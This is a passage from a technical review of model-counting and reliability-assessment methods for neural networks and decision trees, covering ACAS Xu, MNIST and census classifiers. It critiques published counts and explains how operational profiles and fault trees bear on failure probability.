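| Recall | 6.25% | 100% |
| F1-score | 10.9% | 59.3% |

Usman and colleagues point out that this tree has the lowest accuracy and F1-score of all the trees, and use it as an example of what test scores can fail to show. Under the narrower definition, its accuracy would be higher than that of the tree for non-strict orders. The network's recall for connex relations, 0.0865, is similarly low, probably for the same reason.

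This explanation is based on arithmetic from the published tables. The specification files in the project's repository would confirm or refute it. The MCML results offer some support, because their count of connex relations on six nodes is 14,348,907, or 3¹⁵, the total when self-links are required.

The QuantifyML paper reports that MCML and QuantifyML gave exactly the same results for the decision trees. This is good evidence that both tools translated the trees correctly, but the agreement would not reveal a mistake in the predicate if both tools used the same one.

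Counting the positives before looking at any model would have exposed the mismatch. The ground-truth predicate should have as many solutions as an exhaustive data set has positives, but here the count would have been 11,664 solutions against 729 positives. It also helps to check that the predicate reproduces the labels of the training examples. About half the examples in balanced training data are negative, and the predicate would contradict the label of any that were among the 10,935 extra relations it accepted.

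### Running every input instead

Graphs with four nodes don't require a model counter, because a laptop can run a small network on all 65,536 grids in seconds and compare each answer with the correct label. This gives the same four counts without translating the network into C or CNF, and it tests the model that will be used, including its rounding.

QuantifyML could not go much further with networks. The exact and approximate counters both timed out on networks for graphs with more than four nodes. Running every input, by contrast, remains practical for somewhat larger graphs:

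| Nodes | Possible grids | Time at one million grids per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | less than 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 33.6 million | 34 seconds |
| 6 | 68.7 billion | 19 hours |
| 7 | 563 trillion | 18 years |

The network results therefore show that the method works on a small example, but not that it has an advantage over running the model. They could still be used to check the tool, since a full run gives an independent answer for each count.

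Counting was more useful for the decision trees in the MCML experiment. For non-strict orders on seven nodes, which have 2⁴⁹ grids, Usman and colleagues computed all the scores in 3.1 seconds with symmetry breaking and 8.9 seconds without it. For total orders on 13 nodes, the calculation over the full region of 2¹⁶⁹ grids took 51 minutes. With symmetry breaking, MCML also handled relations on 14 nodes, which have 196 entries, in less than four minutes.

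Some of these results could have been obtained more simply. In the full region, an analyst can get the number of accepted grids from the leaf sum, run the tree on a complete list of positives to count the true positives, and subtract that count from the number of accepted grids to get the false positives. This would be easy for non-strict orders on seven nodes, of which there are about 6.1 million. It becomes impractical when there are too many positives to list, as with the 87 billion one-to-one relations on 14 nodes.

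Adding up the leaves does not work in the region with symmetry breaking, where the conditions relate many entries to each other. Random sampling is also slow there, because with eight nodes symmetry breaking can leave only about one in 40,000 grids. MCML took 6.1 seconds to evaluate the tree for injective relations in this region. The false positive rate was 11.1%, compared with 0.39% on the test set. This is the experiment's clearest case of a count revealing errors that ordinary testing had missed.

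### Differences between trees

The two MCML trees for one-to-one relations on 14 nodes disagreed on just under 1% of all grids and shared less than 1% of their accepted grids. Such relations are so rare that almost every grid that either tree accepts is a false positive.

These figures are close to what we would expect if the two trees' mistakes were unrelated. If each tree accepted a random 0.5% of all grids, the two would disagree on 0.995% of them, and both would accept only 0.25% of the grids that at least one accepted. The mistakes may come mostly from chance differences in training rather than from a shared cause. If so, accepting a grid only when both trees accept it would remove more than 99% of the false positives, although it would also reject any valid relation that either tree misses.

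Two trees for the same property can also make different kinds of mistakes. Usman and colleagues trained two trees for antisymmetric relations on five nodes, one with symmetry breaking and one without. Their accuracies over the full region were 94.42% and 99.96%, so the trees disagree on between 5.5% and 5.7% of the 33.6 million grids. Most of these grids are valid relations, because the tree trained with symmetry breaking rejects about 1.47 million of the 1.89 million antisymmetric relations, while the other rejects only a few hundred.

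## Reading counts for safety and robustness properties

Readers can check the scores for graph relations against the known number of relations of each kind. But aircraft advisories and handwritten digits have no ground-truth predicate, so readers have to compare the published counts with each other and with random samples.

### The aircraft network

The original ACAS Xu system uses 45 neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a range of times until the aircraft lose vertical separation. These networks were too large for QuantifyML, so Usman and colleagues used one of them to label 324,193 inputs and trained a smaller, four-layer network on those labels. The smaller network was 96.0% accurate on the test set.

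They then counted how often the small network satisfied nine rules from *Reluplex* (2017). That paper introduced a yes-or-no verifier of the same name and tested it on the original networks. The last column below shows what ApproxMC's guarantee permits, assuming its tolerance was 0.8.

| Property | Rule | Original networks | Small network: test violations | Small network: counted satisfaction rate | Range at tolerance 0.8 |
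|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" does not score worst | 35 violate it, 1 obeys it | 0 of 228 | 73.56% | 46% to 90% |
| 2 | intruder directly ahead: no "clear of conflict" | all 42 tested obey it | no inputs | 32.94% | 13% to 61% |
| 3 | intruder directly ahead, another case: no "clear of conflict" | all 42 tested obey it | no inputs | 0.39% | 0.1% to 1.3% |
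| 4 | intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | obeyed | no inputs | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | consistent advice in one region | obeyed | 1 of 4,063 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | large vertical separation: no strong turn | timed out | 5,680 of 146,243 | timed out | |
| 7 | large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | violated | 0 of 218 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | consistent advice in one region | obeyed | 0 of 1 | 95.31% | 86% to 98.5% |
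| 9 | consistent advice in one region | obeyed | 0 of 62 | 100% | 100% |

The most useful results are for properties 2, 3 and 4. These properties had no test inputs, so the small network's 96.0% test accuracy does not measure how it handles them. They cover some of the most dangerous encounters, and the network did badly on all three. With an intruder directly ahead, it advised "clear of conflict" on about two thirds of the counted inputs for property 2 and nearly all of those for property 3. It never gave the "strong right" that property 4 requires.

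The training data probably contained few inputs from these regions either. The test set was a random half of the data, and if the full data set had included five inputs from one of these regions, the chance of all five falling in the other half would have been only 3%. The network therefore had to extrapolate. Measuring the network on a predefined region reveals this kind of gap, but doing so does not require a model counter. If the network never satisfies property 4, ten random inputs from that property's region would all fail.

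These rates do not describe the original ACAS Xu networks. *Reluplex* reports no violations of properties 2 and 3 on any of the 42 networks tested, or of property 4 on the one network it applies to. The small network did better on property 7. The verifier found a violation in the original network, but the counter found none in the small one.

Some of the rules may not suit the small network. Properties 4 to 9 each concern one original network. Property 7, for instance, assumes that the previous advisory was "weak left". If the labels came from a network for a different previous advisory, they would not have taught the small network this rule. Property 1 is also awkward because it concerns the worst-scoring advisory, whereas the training labels named only the best one. The *Reluplex* researchers later judged violations of property 1 acceptable even for the original networks. Those networks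 favour repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score badly even when the intruder is far away.

### How precise are the aircraft percentages?

Usman and colleagues do not state the tolerance they used, but their counts suggest it was not much below 0.8. At that tolerance, ApproxMC multiplies a cell count of at most 72 by a power of two. All 13 nonzero counts in the aircraft table match, to the three published digits, a power of two multiplied by a whole number no greater than 72. For property 1, they match 48 × 2³⁰⁸ satisfying inputs and 69 × 2³⁰⁶ violating ones. A much smaller tolerance would allow larger cells, and some of the 13 counts would then probably need a number above 72. NPAQ's rates, which come from ApproxMC at a tolerance of 0.8, show the same pattern. For example, one of its trojan success rates is 70.31%, or 45/64.

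The tolerance was therefore probably 0.8. At that setting, the ratio of two counts can be wrong by a factor of 3.24, so the guarantee only places property 1's satisfaction rate between about 46% and 90%. If each count has 80% confidence, that range has only 60% confidence. ApproxMC's actual errors are usually much smaller, but the method does not guarantee the precision implied by "73.56%".

Sampling would have been more precise and much faster than the counts, which took 56 minutes for property 1. If the rule sets simple limits on each input, a program can run enough random inputs in about a second to bring the error down to one percentage point.

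The zero counts don't have this problem, because ApproxMC's zeros are exact. But for property 5, the count of zero conflicts with the test set, which contains one violation. The formula and the test may have used slightly different limits for the region, or the C program may round differently from the trained network. An error in the translation, the counter or the published table could also explain the conflict. An analyst could narrow this down by fixing the formula's inputs to that test input's values and running a SAT solver. If the solver finds no solution, the formula excludes the input or gives it a different advisory. If it finds one, the counter or the table is wrong.

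### Which flight situations did the count cover?

Approximation error cannot explain why all 228 test inputs for property 1 passed. Even if the true satisfaction rate were 90%, the chance that 228 random inputs would all pass would be about one in 27 billion. Either the count is wrong, or the test inputs were spread over the region very differently from the counted ones.

The sizes of the regions suggest that the counted inputs are spread differently from the test inputs. The region for property 1 has about 3.4 × 10⁹⁴ counted inputs, roughly 150 million times as many as the region for property 5, but the test set contains 228 inputs for property 1 and 4,063 for property 5. If the inputs are 64-bit floating-point numbers, most of the counted ones are extremely close to zero. A region where several input variables can be zero would then contain far more bit patterns than a region of similar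 volume where they can't. A missing upper limit in the C program could also make a region far too large.

Usman and colleagues do not describe how they represented the inputs, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right. Either way, it would be unsafe to read 73.56% as a share of flight situations. But if the formula is correct, the finding that no input satisfies property 4 holds however the inputs are weighted.

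Ordinary test data have an advantage when they cover a property's region well, as they do for property 6. About 90% of the test inputs fall in that region, and 3.9% of those violate the rule. The counter did not finish counting the violations within 5,000 seconds.

### Ten handwritten digits

For the robustness study, Usman and colleagues trained one decision tree on MNIST. The tree had a test accuracy of 83.64%. They took one image of each digit and defined a region around it by letting every pixel change by one brightness level. They counted the images in each region that the tree labeled correctly, and also ran the tree on random images from each region.

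| Digit | Counted rate | As a fraction | Rate in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.67% | 2/3 | 67.05% |
| 1 | 32.81% | 21/64 | 32.66% |
| 2 | 25.00% | 1/4 | 25.30% |
| 3 | 99.99% | | 93.62% |
| 4 | 99.99% | | 63.58% |
| 5 | 99.99% | | 100% |
| 6 | 50.00% | 1/2 | 50.21% |
| 7 | 99.99% | | 100% |
| 8 | 99.99% | | 100% |
| 9 | 37.50% | 3/8 | 38.12% |

The rates are simple fractions because each depends on only a few pixels. Most of the decision tree's thresholds are too far from the original brightness for a change of one level to cross them. A pixel that can affect the result divides the region into halves if it is black, because its brightness can only stay at 0 or rise to 1, and into thirds if it is grey, because it can take three values.

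Suppose the tree recognises the 2 only if two particular black pixels both stay at 0. Each stays at 0 in half of the region, so the rate is 1/4. If the tree instead needs one particular black pixel and at least one of two others to stay at 0, the rate is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. A single grey pixel can produce a rate of 2/3, while a rate of 21/64 requires at least six pixels if each has two possible values.

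These rates show a real weakness in the tree. It can change its answer because a background pixel has brightness 1 instead of 0, a difference people cannot see. Usman and colleagues conclude that the tree is most vulnerable around the images of 1, 2 and 9, but they used only one image per digit, so this is weak evidence about 1s, 2s and 9s in general.

### The image of a 4

The sampled rates match the counts well for the five images with simple fractions. For the 4, the count is 99.99% but the sampled rate is 63.58%. If the count were right, 10,000 samples should contain about one wrong label, but they contained 3,642. Chance cannot explain this gap, or the 638 wrong labels in the samples for the 3.

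A general fault in the sampling or the translation is unlikely, because it would probably have affected the other images too. There are several possible causes specific to these two images:

- The count and the samples may have used different original images.
- The formula may have used the wrong label or the wrong limits for some pixels.
- The C program may contain an error in a part of the tree that only these images reach.
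- Someone may have copied a number into the wrong place.

The table does contain at least one copying error. It gives a rate of 47.40% for the 6 in both the 100-image and 1,000-image columns, and 38.20% for the 9 in both. The 100-image rates are impossible because a sample of 100 can only give whole percentages. This makes a copying error plausible for the 4 but doesn't prove one.

The sampled rate for the 3 is close to 15/16, or 93.75%, which four black pixels could produce. This is slight evidence for the samples over the count. The leaf-sum method would take seconds to show which is correct for both images.

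For the three images with no sampled failures, Usman and colleagues take the counted rate of 99.99% as evidence of subtle adversarial inputs that sampling missed. This is possible, since at a true rate of exactly 99.99% a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no failures, but the chance that all three samples contain none is only about 5%. The true rates may be closer to 100%, or exactly 100% if the 0.01% shortfall is a rounding error. A SAT solver could settle this by finding a misclassified input for each image or proving that none exists.

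### NPAQ and adversarial inputs

Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 binarized networks with four different designs, including versions saved at different stages of training. These produced 1,056 formulas: 960 about adversarial inputs, 60 about trojans and 36 about fairness. NPAQ solved all but 31 within 24 hours each, and 27 of those came from the largest design.

The table shows the share of nearby images that received a different label from the original, averaged over 30 test images. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 30 counts did not finish.

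| Hidden neurons per block | Test accuracy | At most 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% (4) |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% (1) | 21.2% (4) | 38.7% (17) |

Baluta and colleagues conclude that the first network, despite its low accuracy, has fewer adversarial inputs than the others for up to five flips. Their figures support this only at five flips. For two, three and four flips, the network with 100 and 50 neurons has fewer.

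They also say that the most accurate network has the most adversarial inputs. This too is true only at five flips, where 17 of that network's 30 counts did not finish. Its average of 38.7% presumably covers only the 13 images whose counts finished. If the other 17 averaged less than about 20%, its overall average would fall below that of the network with 50 and 20 neurons. That is quite possible, because the most accurate network averaged 21.2% at four flips.

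Running the networks on every neighbour of each image would have given exact answers. An image has about 79 million neighbours within five flips, so four networks and 30 images would require 9.5 billion runs. At a million runs per second, this would take less than three hours and also give the results for two, three and four flips.

### Did hardening make the networks more robust?

Baluta and colleagues also tested two defences that retrain a network on adversarial images with up to two changed pixels. One creates these images in advance and adds them to the training set. The other creates them during retraining and replaces half of each training batch with them. They saved each of the four designs after one and five rounds of retraining with each defence, which gave 16 hardened networks.

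In 11 of the 16 cases, the hardened network had more adversarial inputs than the original. Baluta and colleagues take this as confirmation of an earlier suggestion that plain binarized networks can be more robust than hardened ones, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If hardening made no difference and the cases were independent, the hardened network would have more adversarial inputs in 11 or more cases about 10% of the time. The cases were also not independent, because several networks came from the same original.

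The differences are also well within the tolerance. The largest increase, from an average of 518 adversarial images to 961, is a factor of 1.86, while approximation error alone could produce a factor of 3.24. Averaging over 30 images probably makes the real error much smaller. But each region contains only 5,051 images, so a laptop could have counted the adversarial ones exactly in a fraction of a second.

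The results show that these defences were unreliable. The first reduced the average number of adversarial images in two of eight cases, and the second in three of eight.

### Trojan success on noise and on digits

In the trojan tests, Baluta and colleagues trained the four designs to give one of five target labels whenever a trigger appeared, and saved each network after 1, 10 and 30 rounds of training. They measured how often the trigger produced the target label, both on test images with the trigger and over all 2⁹⁶ possible images that contain it.

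The two measures often gave different results. With 9 as the target label, the network with 100 hidden neurons gave that label to 77.70% of the test images after 30 rounds, but to only 0.19% of all images with the trigger. The same round was best on both measures in only ten of the 20 combinations of design and target.

Baluta and colleagues correctly conclude that an attack chosen for its success on test images can fail on most other images with the trigger. But nearly all of those other images look like random noise, so the 77.70% success rate on test images is more useful to an attacker who wants to fool a digit reader.

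### Fairness on census records

In the fairness tests, changing marital status, gender or race left the predicted income category unchanged for 72.5% to 89.2% of profiles across the four networks, averaging 81%.

Changing "female" to "male" raised the prediction more often than it lowered it in two of the four networks, and lowered it more often in the other two. Changing "married" to "divorced" lowered it more often in all four. The paper's text describes the second change as moving predictions from low to high income, but its table shows the opposite. The text is probably wrong, because its description of the gender results matches the table's column definitions.

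If one count is more than 3.24 times the other, approximation error within the guaranteed tolerance cannot reverse their order. Five of the twelve comparisons meet this condition, including all four for marital status. The order in the other seven may still be right, but the guarantee doesn't establish it.

The counts include profiles that never occur, so these percentages show that the networks use the sensitive features, but not how many real people would receive a different prediction.

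### Checks on a published count

These cases suggest several checks, each of which can detect different errors:

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| sample the counted region and run the trained model | an error in the formula, the region, the counter or the published figure |
| enter known test results into the formula | a mismatch between the formula and the trained model |
| add counts that should cover the whole region | a missing or double-counted group, or a large approximation error |
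| repeat the count with a smaller tolerance | approximation error |
| use another counter on the same formula | a bug in the counter |
| use another method that starts from the trained model | an error in the translation |
| sample by volume or by expected use | a result that depends on the weighting |

Sampling should usually come first because it takes little compute and covers the most kinds of error. With 10,000 samples, a gap of more than about 1.4 percentage points between the sampled rate and an exact count needs an explanation. The samples must be weighted the same way as the count. For the aircraft network, this means drawing random bit patterns within the region. Drawing flight situations evenly by volume would show how much the input representation affects the result. If only a limit on the violation rate matters, the PROVERO test from Baluta and colleagues is enough.

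When related counts are already available, adding them up is an easy way to check their accuracy. In NPAQ's fairness tests, the shares of profiles whose prediction stayed the same, rose or fell should total 100%. The published totals range from 98.4% to 103.1%, which suggests that the errors were far smaller than the tolerance allows.

Baluta and colleagues also varied the tolerance for three fairness formulas. Reducing it from 0.8 to 0.1 changed the counts by less than 10% but raised the time from about 20 minutes to between three and nine hours. When they also raised the confidence from 80% to 99%, two of the counts took about 15 hours and the third did not finish within 24. A smaller tolerance is therefore worth the time mainly when a conclusion depends on a small difference, and it cannot correct a wrong formula.

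For the same reason, a second tool is most informative when it shares as little as possible with the first. Running ProjMC and ApproxMC on the same formula tests only the counters. For the image of the 4, the leaf-sum method would work directly on the scikit-learn tree, without the C program, CBMC or the counter.

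## From a satisfaction rate to a reliability claim

In software engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure under stated conditions of use, for a stated time or number of demands. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to respond, which for a classifier usually means one input. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on one input drawn from its operational profile, the distribution of inputs it receives in use. If this probability is p and demands are independent, the probability of no failures in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ.

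A violation rate that weights all inputs equally contains no information about use. Suppose an input region consists of two cells of equal size:

| Cell | Share of the region | Share of use | Failure rate within the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| common | 50% | 99% | 0.00001 |
| rare | 50% | 1% | 0.01 |

The two ways of averaging give very different results:

- equal weights: 0.5 × 0.00001 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005
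- operational profile: 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

The equal-weight rate of 0.005 overestimates the probability of failure on demand, which is 0.00011, by a factor of about 45. At 0.00011, the system has about a one-in-three chance of getting through 10,000 demands without failing, while at 0.005 it would almost certainly fail at least once. If the two cells swapped their shares of use, the probability of failure on demand would rise to 0.0099, but the equal-weight rate would not change.

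The calculation also assumes that every failure violates the specification. If the specification only forbids left turns, the violation rate leaves out every other kind of failure.

### Bounding the failure probability

An analyst who does not know the whole profile can still derive a limit from one fact about it. Let u(x) be the probability of input x under equal weighting and Op(x) its probability in use. Suppose no input is more than M times as likely in use as under equal weighting, so Op(x) ≤ M × u(x) for every x. Adding up over the violating inputs gives

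probability of failure on demand = Σ Op(x) ≤ Σ M × u(x) = M × violation rate

The same argument works for continuous inputs, using probability densities. If some inputs encountered in use fall outside the region, the analyst has to add their total probability to the bound.

In the two-cell example, if the inputs within each cell are equally likely, M is 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98 and the bound is 0.0099, which is 90 times the true failure probability. But M is the same whichever cell is more common, and if the shares of use were swapped, the failure probability would be 0.0099.

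Without a limit on M, a violation rate above zero doesn't limit how often the model fails in use, because every demand could be the same violating input. In a region with N equally weighted inputs, M can be as high as N. The bound is then the number of violations, which is at least 1, so it rules nothing out. A proof that the region contains no violations needs no limit on M, because it holds for every profile.

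M grows quickly with the number of inputs. If a network has five independent sensor readings, and some values of each are three times as likely in use as under equal weighting, M is 3⁵ = 243. A violation rate of 0.1% then shows only that the failure probability is at most 24%. To show that this probability is below 0.01%, the analyst would need a violation rate below about one in 2.4 million.

The bound is usually useless for images. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images with 100 black-or-white pixels. If all the images a system receives come from a set of 2⁶⁰ of these, M is at least 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

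Dividing the region into cells helps if the analyst knows how often inputs fall in each one. The analyst can then apply the bound within each cell, multiply it by the cell's share of use, and add the results. If all inputs within every cell are equally likely, M is 1 for each cell and the sum is the exact failure probability, 0.00011 in the example.

### Counting failures in ordinary programs

Researchers met the same problem when they applied model counting to conventional software. One test program in *Quantifying Software Reliability via Model-Counting* calculates square roots of whole numbers, but a programming error makes it return wrong results for inputs above 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. They counted 2³⁰ failures among the 2³¹ non-negative inputs, a violation rate of 50%. But a user's failure rate would be 0% if all their inputs were below a billion and 100% if all were above 1.1 billion.

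Another program rounds floating-point numbers down and fails on about 1.5 × 2⁹⁵ of the 2¹²⁷ positive inputs, or one in 2.9 billion. This counts the bit patterns that trigger the error, but doesn't measure how often a user would encounter them. The paper says that its method estimates the probability of failure only if inputs are uniformly distributed, and that other distributions would require a counter that handles both weights and projection.

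It also covers programs whose result depends on something other than the input, such as the contents of uninitialised memory. One of its example programs always fails on half of the inputs and may fail on any of the others. If all inputs are equally likely, the failure probability is therefore between 50% and 100%. Narrowing that range requires probabilities for the memory contents as well as for the inputs.

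Filieri and colleagues include the operational profile, which they call a usage profile, in their probabilistic symbolic execution. Suppose a program accepts whole-number temperatures from 0 to 99 and fails at 90 and above. With equal weight on every temperature, the failure rate is 10%. In use, 80% of the temperatures are between 20 and 39, and the other 20% are spread evenly over the remaining 80 values. Ten of those 80 values cause a failure, so the failure probability is 0.2 × 10/80 = 2.5%. The tool makes this calculation for each path through the program by counting the inputs that follow the path within each part of the profile.

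Some paths may be too long to analyse completely. Filieri and colleagues group these separately as paths with unknown outcomes. If failing paths account for 1% of use and unknown paths for 2%, the failure probability is between 1% and 3%.

The probability of very rare failures is still difficult to estimate. Luo, Filieri and Zhou consider existing techniques too limited in the size and kinds of program they can handle, so *SYMPAIS* combines symbolic analysis with importance sampling.

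### Probabilities for neural networks

*Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* (Converse, Filieri and colleagues, 2020) extends this line of research to neural networks. It presents SpaceScanner, which runs a network on concrete inputs and records the symbolic conditions that lead to each response. The tool skips inputs whose response it has already seen, so each new input adds another part of the input space. It then calculates the probability of the parts it has explored and gives an interval certain to contain the true failure probability. If the explored parts cover 95% of use and violations within them account for 1% of all use, the failure probability is between 1% and 6%. Exploring more of the space narrows the interval.

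Converse and colleagues argue that statistical tests can underestimate the effect of unlikely inputs. In the two-cell example, the rare cell causes 91% of all failures, but a test with 10,000 inputs drawn from the operational profile would include about 100 from that cell. The test has a one-in-three chance of finding no failures.

They applied SpaceScanner to fairness, robustness and sensitivity. A companion paper, *On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks* (Păsăreanu, Converse and colleagues, 2020), analyses the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Faster tools followed, including PV from Boetius and colleagues. *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026) proposes two new ways to approximate how probabilities pass through a network. All these methods need the input distribution. Engineers may be able to estimate it from flight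 records for a handful of sensor readings, but estimating it for camera images is much harder.

### Cell-based assessment

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, estimate the distribution and the failure rates together. Their measure is the probability of misclassification per input, which is the probability of failure on demand for a classifier. The method has four steps:

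1. Divide the input space into cells small enough for all inputs in a cell to have the same correct label.
2. Estimate each cell's share of use from recorded inputs. Kernel density estimation does this by spreading a little probability around every recorded input and adding up the results.
3. Run the classifier on random inputs from each cell and record the share it misclassifies.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of use and add up the products.

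Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three artificial sets of points in a square and on two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). The running example has 62,500 cells. For images, they used a neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, then divided this smaller space into cells. Even so, they could assess only the most probable 170,000 cells for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At the published speeds, assessing these cells one at a time would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR10.

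| Data | Test error | Average failure rate, equal weights | Average failure rate, weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| points, running example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The weights matter most for MNIST, where they reduce the estimate by about two thirds. They raise the estimate in the running example, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the border between the two labels, where inputs are also most common. For CIFAR10, the estimated profile is fairly flat and the weights make almost no difference.

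Assessing only the most probable cells can miss most of the risk. Zhao and colleagues suggest continuing until the assessed cells cover, for example, 99% of use. They propose either assuming that the remaining cells always fail or giving them the average failure rate of the assessed ones. In the two-cell example, this would leave out the cell that causes 91% of the failures. Assuming that this cell always fails would give an overall failure probability of 1%, about 90 times too high. Giving it the average rate would give 0.001%, 11 times too low.

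### Where the correct labels come from

The estimates for the three sets of points are all lower than the test error, which is hard to reconcile with the method's assumption that the recorded data represent use. Zhao and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, ordinary test error already estimates the same failure probability. In the running example, the test error is 1.80%, but the cell-based method estimates 0.49%, with a 97.5% upper limit close to 0.49%.

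Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness, but it could also come from the rule for labelling cells. A cell that contains recorded inputs takes their label, and if their labels differ, the method assumes that the classifier always fails there. A cell with no recorded inputs takes the label that the classifier itself predicts most often there. A classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell therefore receives a failure rate of zero for that cell. This would also explain why the estimate is about a tenth of the test error for the sparse data, where more cells are likely to be empty, but two thirds of it for the dense data.

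The narrow upper limit equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the published variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance. If the published column contains variances, the limit should be about 0.88%. If it contains standard deviations under the wrong heading, the limit matches the formula but still does not allow for wrong labels in empty cells.

Perception has no complete specification, so any such method needs another source of labels. Zhao and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that images with different labels are some distance apart in common data sets, usually several times farther than the changes that robustness studies allow. One human label should then be correct for every input in a small enough cell. They estimate this distance using the closest pair of recorded inputs with different labels. More data can only reduce this minimum, so the estimate tends to be too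 high. In the running example, the estimate was 0.004013 and the cells were 0.004 wide, which leaves almost no margin.

For images, the estimates are higher than the test error, probably because the method tests random changes to the pixels around each image. It assumes all these changes are equally likely, although real changes may come from lighting, distance or viewing angle. The CIFAR10 estimate of 23.4% is therefore the failure probability on slightly noisy photographs, and the probability with a real camera could be much higher or lower.

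Human labels on a random sample of inputs from actual use would avoid both problems. The limits for plain sampling would then apply directly to the failure probability, without cells. Cells are worthwhile when labels are expensive and one label can safely cover many nearby inputs.

### The vehicle studies

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to robots. The first study simulates an underwater vehicle that inspects equipment. Its object detector must recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage, in images with 196,608 colour values each. The second study uses a real ground vehicle that reads five kinds of traffic sign.

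To save time, Dong and colleagues assess randomly chosen regions around recorded images and weight each region by its estimated probability in use. This appears to count the profile twice. If the recorded images represent use, common situations already appear more often among them, and the weights increase their influence a second time. Suppose that, in the two-cell example, 99 of 100 recordings come from the common cell and one comes from the rare cell. A plain average of their local failure rates gives the correct value, 0.00011. Adding weights of 0.99 and 0.01 reduces the result to 0.000011, a tenth of the correct value.

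Dong and colleagues also plot the plain average, but they describe it as the result for a flat profile. If the recordings represent use, the plain average is the better of the two estimates. The extra weights would be appropriate if someone had chosen the regions evenly across the input space.

The comparison between training methods is still informative. Training on deliberately altered images made the underwater detector more reliable by this measure. For the ground vehicle, the same kind of training reduced the detector's average precision on ordinary images from 0.98 to about 0.81, which a robustness score alone would not show. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

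### Profiles that are uncertain or change

Developers often have to assess a model before anyone has used it. Training data are a poor substitute for records of use because developers often collect similar numbers of examples for each label, even if some labels are more common in use. Dong and colleagues suggest building an operational data set from earlier products, simulations and expert judgement. The inputs don't need labels for this purpose, so they are easier to collect.

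An analyst can also calculate the failure probability for a range of profiles. If the rare cell in the example receives 2% of use instead of 1%, the failure probability nearly doubles, from 0.00011 to 0.00021. If the analyst is confident only that the share is below 5%, the failure probability could be as high as 0.00051. A claim based on the upper end of the range remains valid if the profile changes within that range. Bishop and Povyakalo earlier derived similar conservative limits for systems whose profile in testing differs from their profile in use.

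Changes within a cell are harder to detect. The inputs in the rare cell could all move towards the 1% of it where the system fails, while the cell's share of use stays the same. Smaller cells reduce this risk, but estimating their shares takes more data.

Monitoring the system in use can show when the profile has changed. If the monitor can identify which cell each input belongs to, about 1,600 inputs would usually be enough to detect that the rare cell's share has risen from 1% to 2%. Dong and colleagues propose updating the profile while the system runs and revising the safety argument when the profile changes. This works for gradual change, but a sudden change could cause an accident before the monitor has enough data.

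### Failures that cluster in time

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that demands are independent, but a camera can take many pictures of the same object in a few seconds. If the classifier misreads one of them, it will probably misread the next.

Suppose a classifier misreads one image in 1,000, and the vehicle ignores an object only after five misreadings in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of misreading five given images would be 0.001⁵, or one in a quadrillion. But if a classifier with the same error rate makes its errors in runs of 1,000 images whenever the water is cloudy, the vehicle will ignore objects in every such run.

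A better choice of demand can solve much of this problem. For the vehicle, a demand could be one encounter with an object, and a failure could be not recognising the object in time to keep a safe distance. Encounters on different days are much closer to independent than consecutive images are. However, the specification then has to cover a sequence of images and the vehicle's movement, so the input region is far larger. Dong and colleagues assess only the classification of single images and leave detection timing and object tracking to future work.

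### From the component to the system

A classifier's failure probability differs from the vehicle's accident probability because some misclassifications are harmless. Mistaking a green traffic light for red causes a delay, but the reverse can cause a crash. Other parts of the system may also prevent an accident after a misclassification, or cause one when the classifier is right.

Dong and colleagues connect the two levels with a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to an accident. They first examine how each flow of data in the vehicle could go wrong. For example, a wrong label from the object detector could cause erratic navigation and then a collision. Each chain of events becomes a branch of the tree.

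For instance, suppose an underwater vehicle comes too close to a pipe if the classifier misreads the pipe and the sonar also misses it, or if the steering fails. With failure probabilities per encounter of 0.001 for the classifier, 0.01 for the sonar and 0.00001 for the steering, the total is approximately

0.001 × 0.01 + 0.00001 = 0.00002

The multiplication assumes that the classifier and the sonar fail independently. If seaweed on the pipe interferes with both, and the sonar misses half of the pipes that the classifier misreads, the total is 0.00051, about 25 times higher. The analyst therefore needs to know how often the sonar works when the classifier fails, which testing each component separately does not show.

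A fault tree can also be used in reverse, to calculate how often a component may fail from the highest acceptable probability of system failure. If the highest acceptable probability of coming too close is 0.0001 per encounter, and the sonar misses half of the misread pipes, the classifier must fail in less than 0.018% of encounters. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the acceptable level on the performance of human divers or remote operators, but find that a lack of records could make this difficult.

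### Standards and regulators

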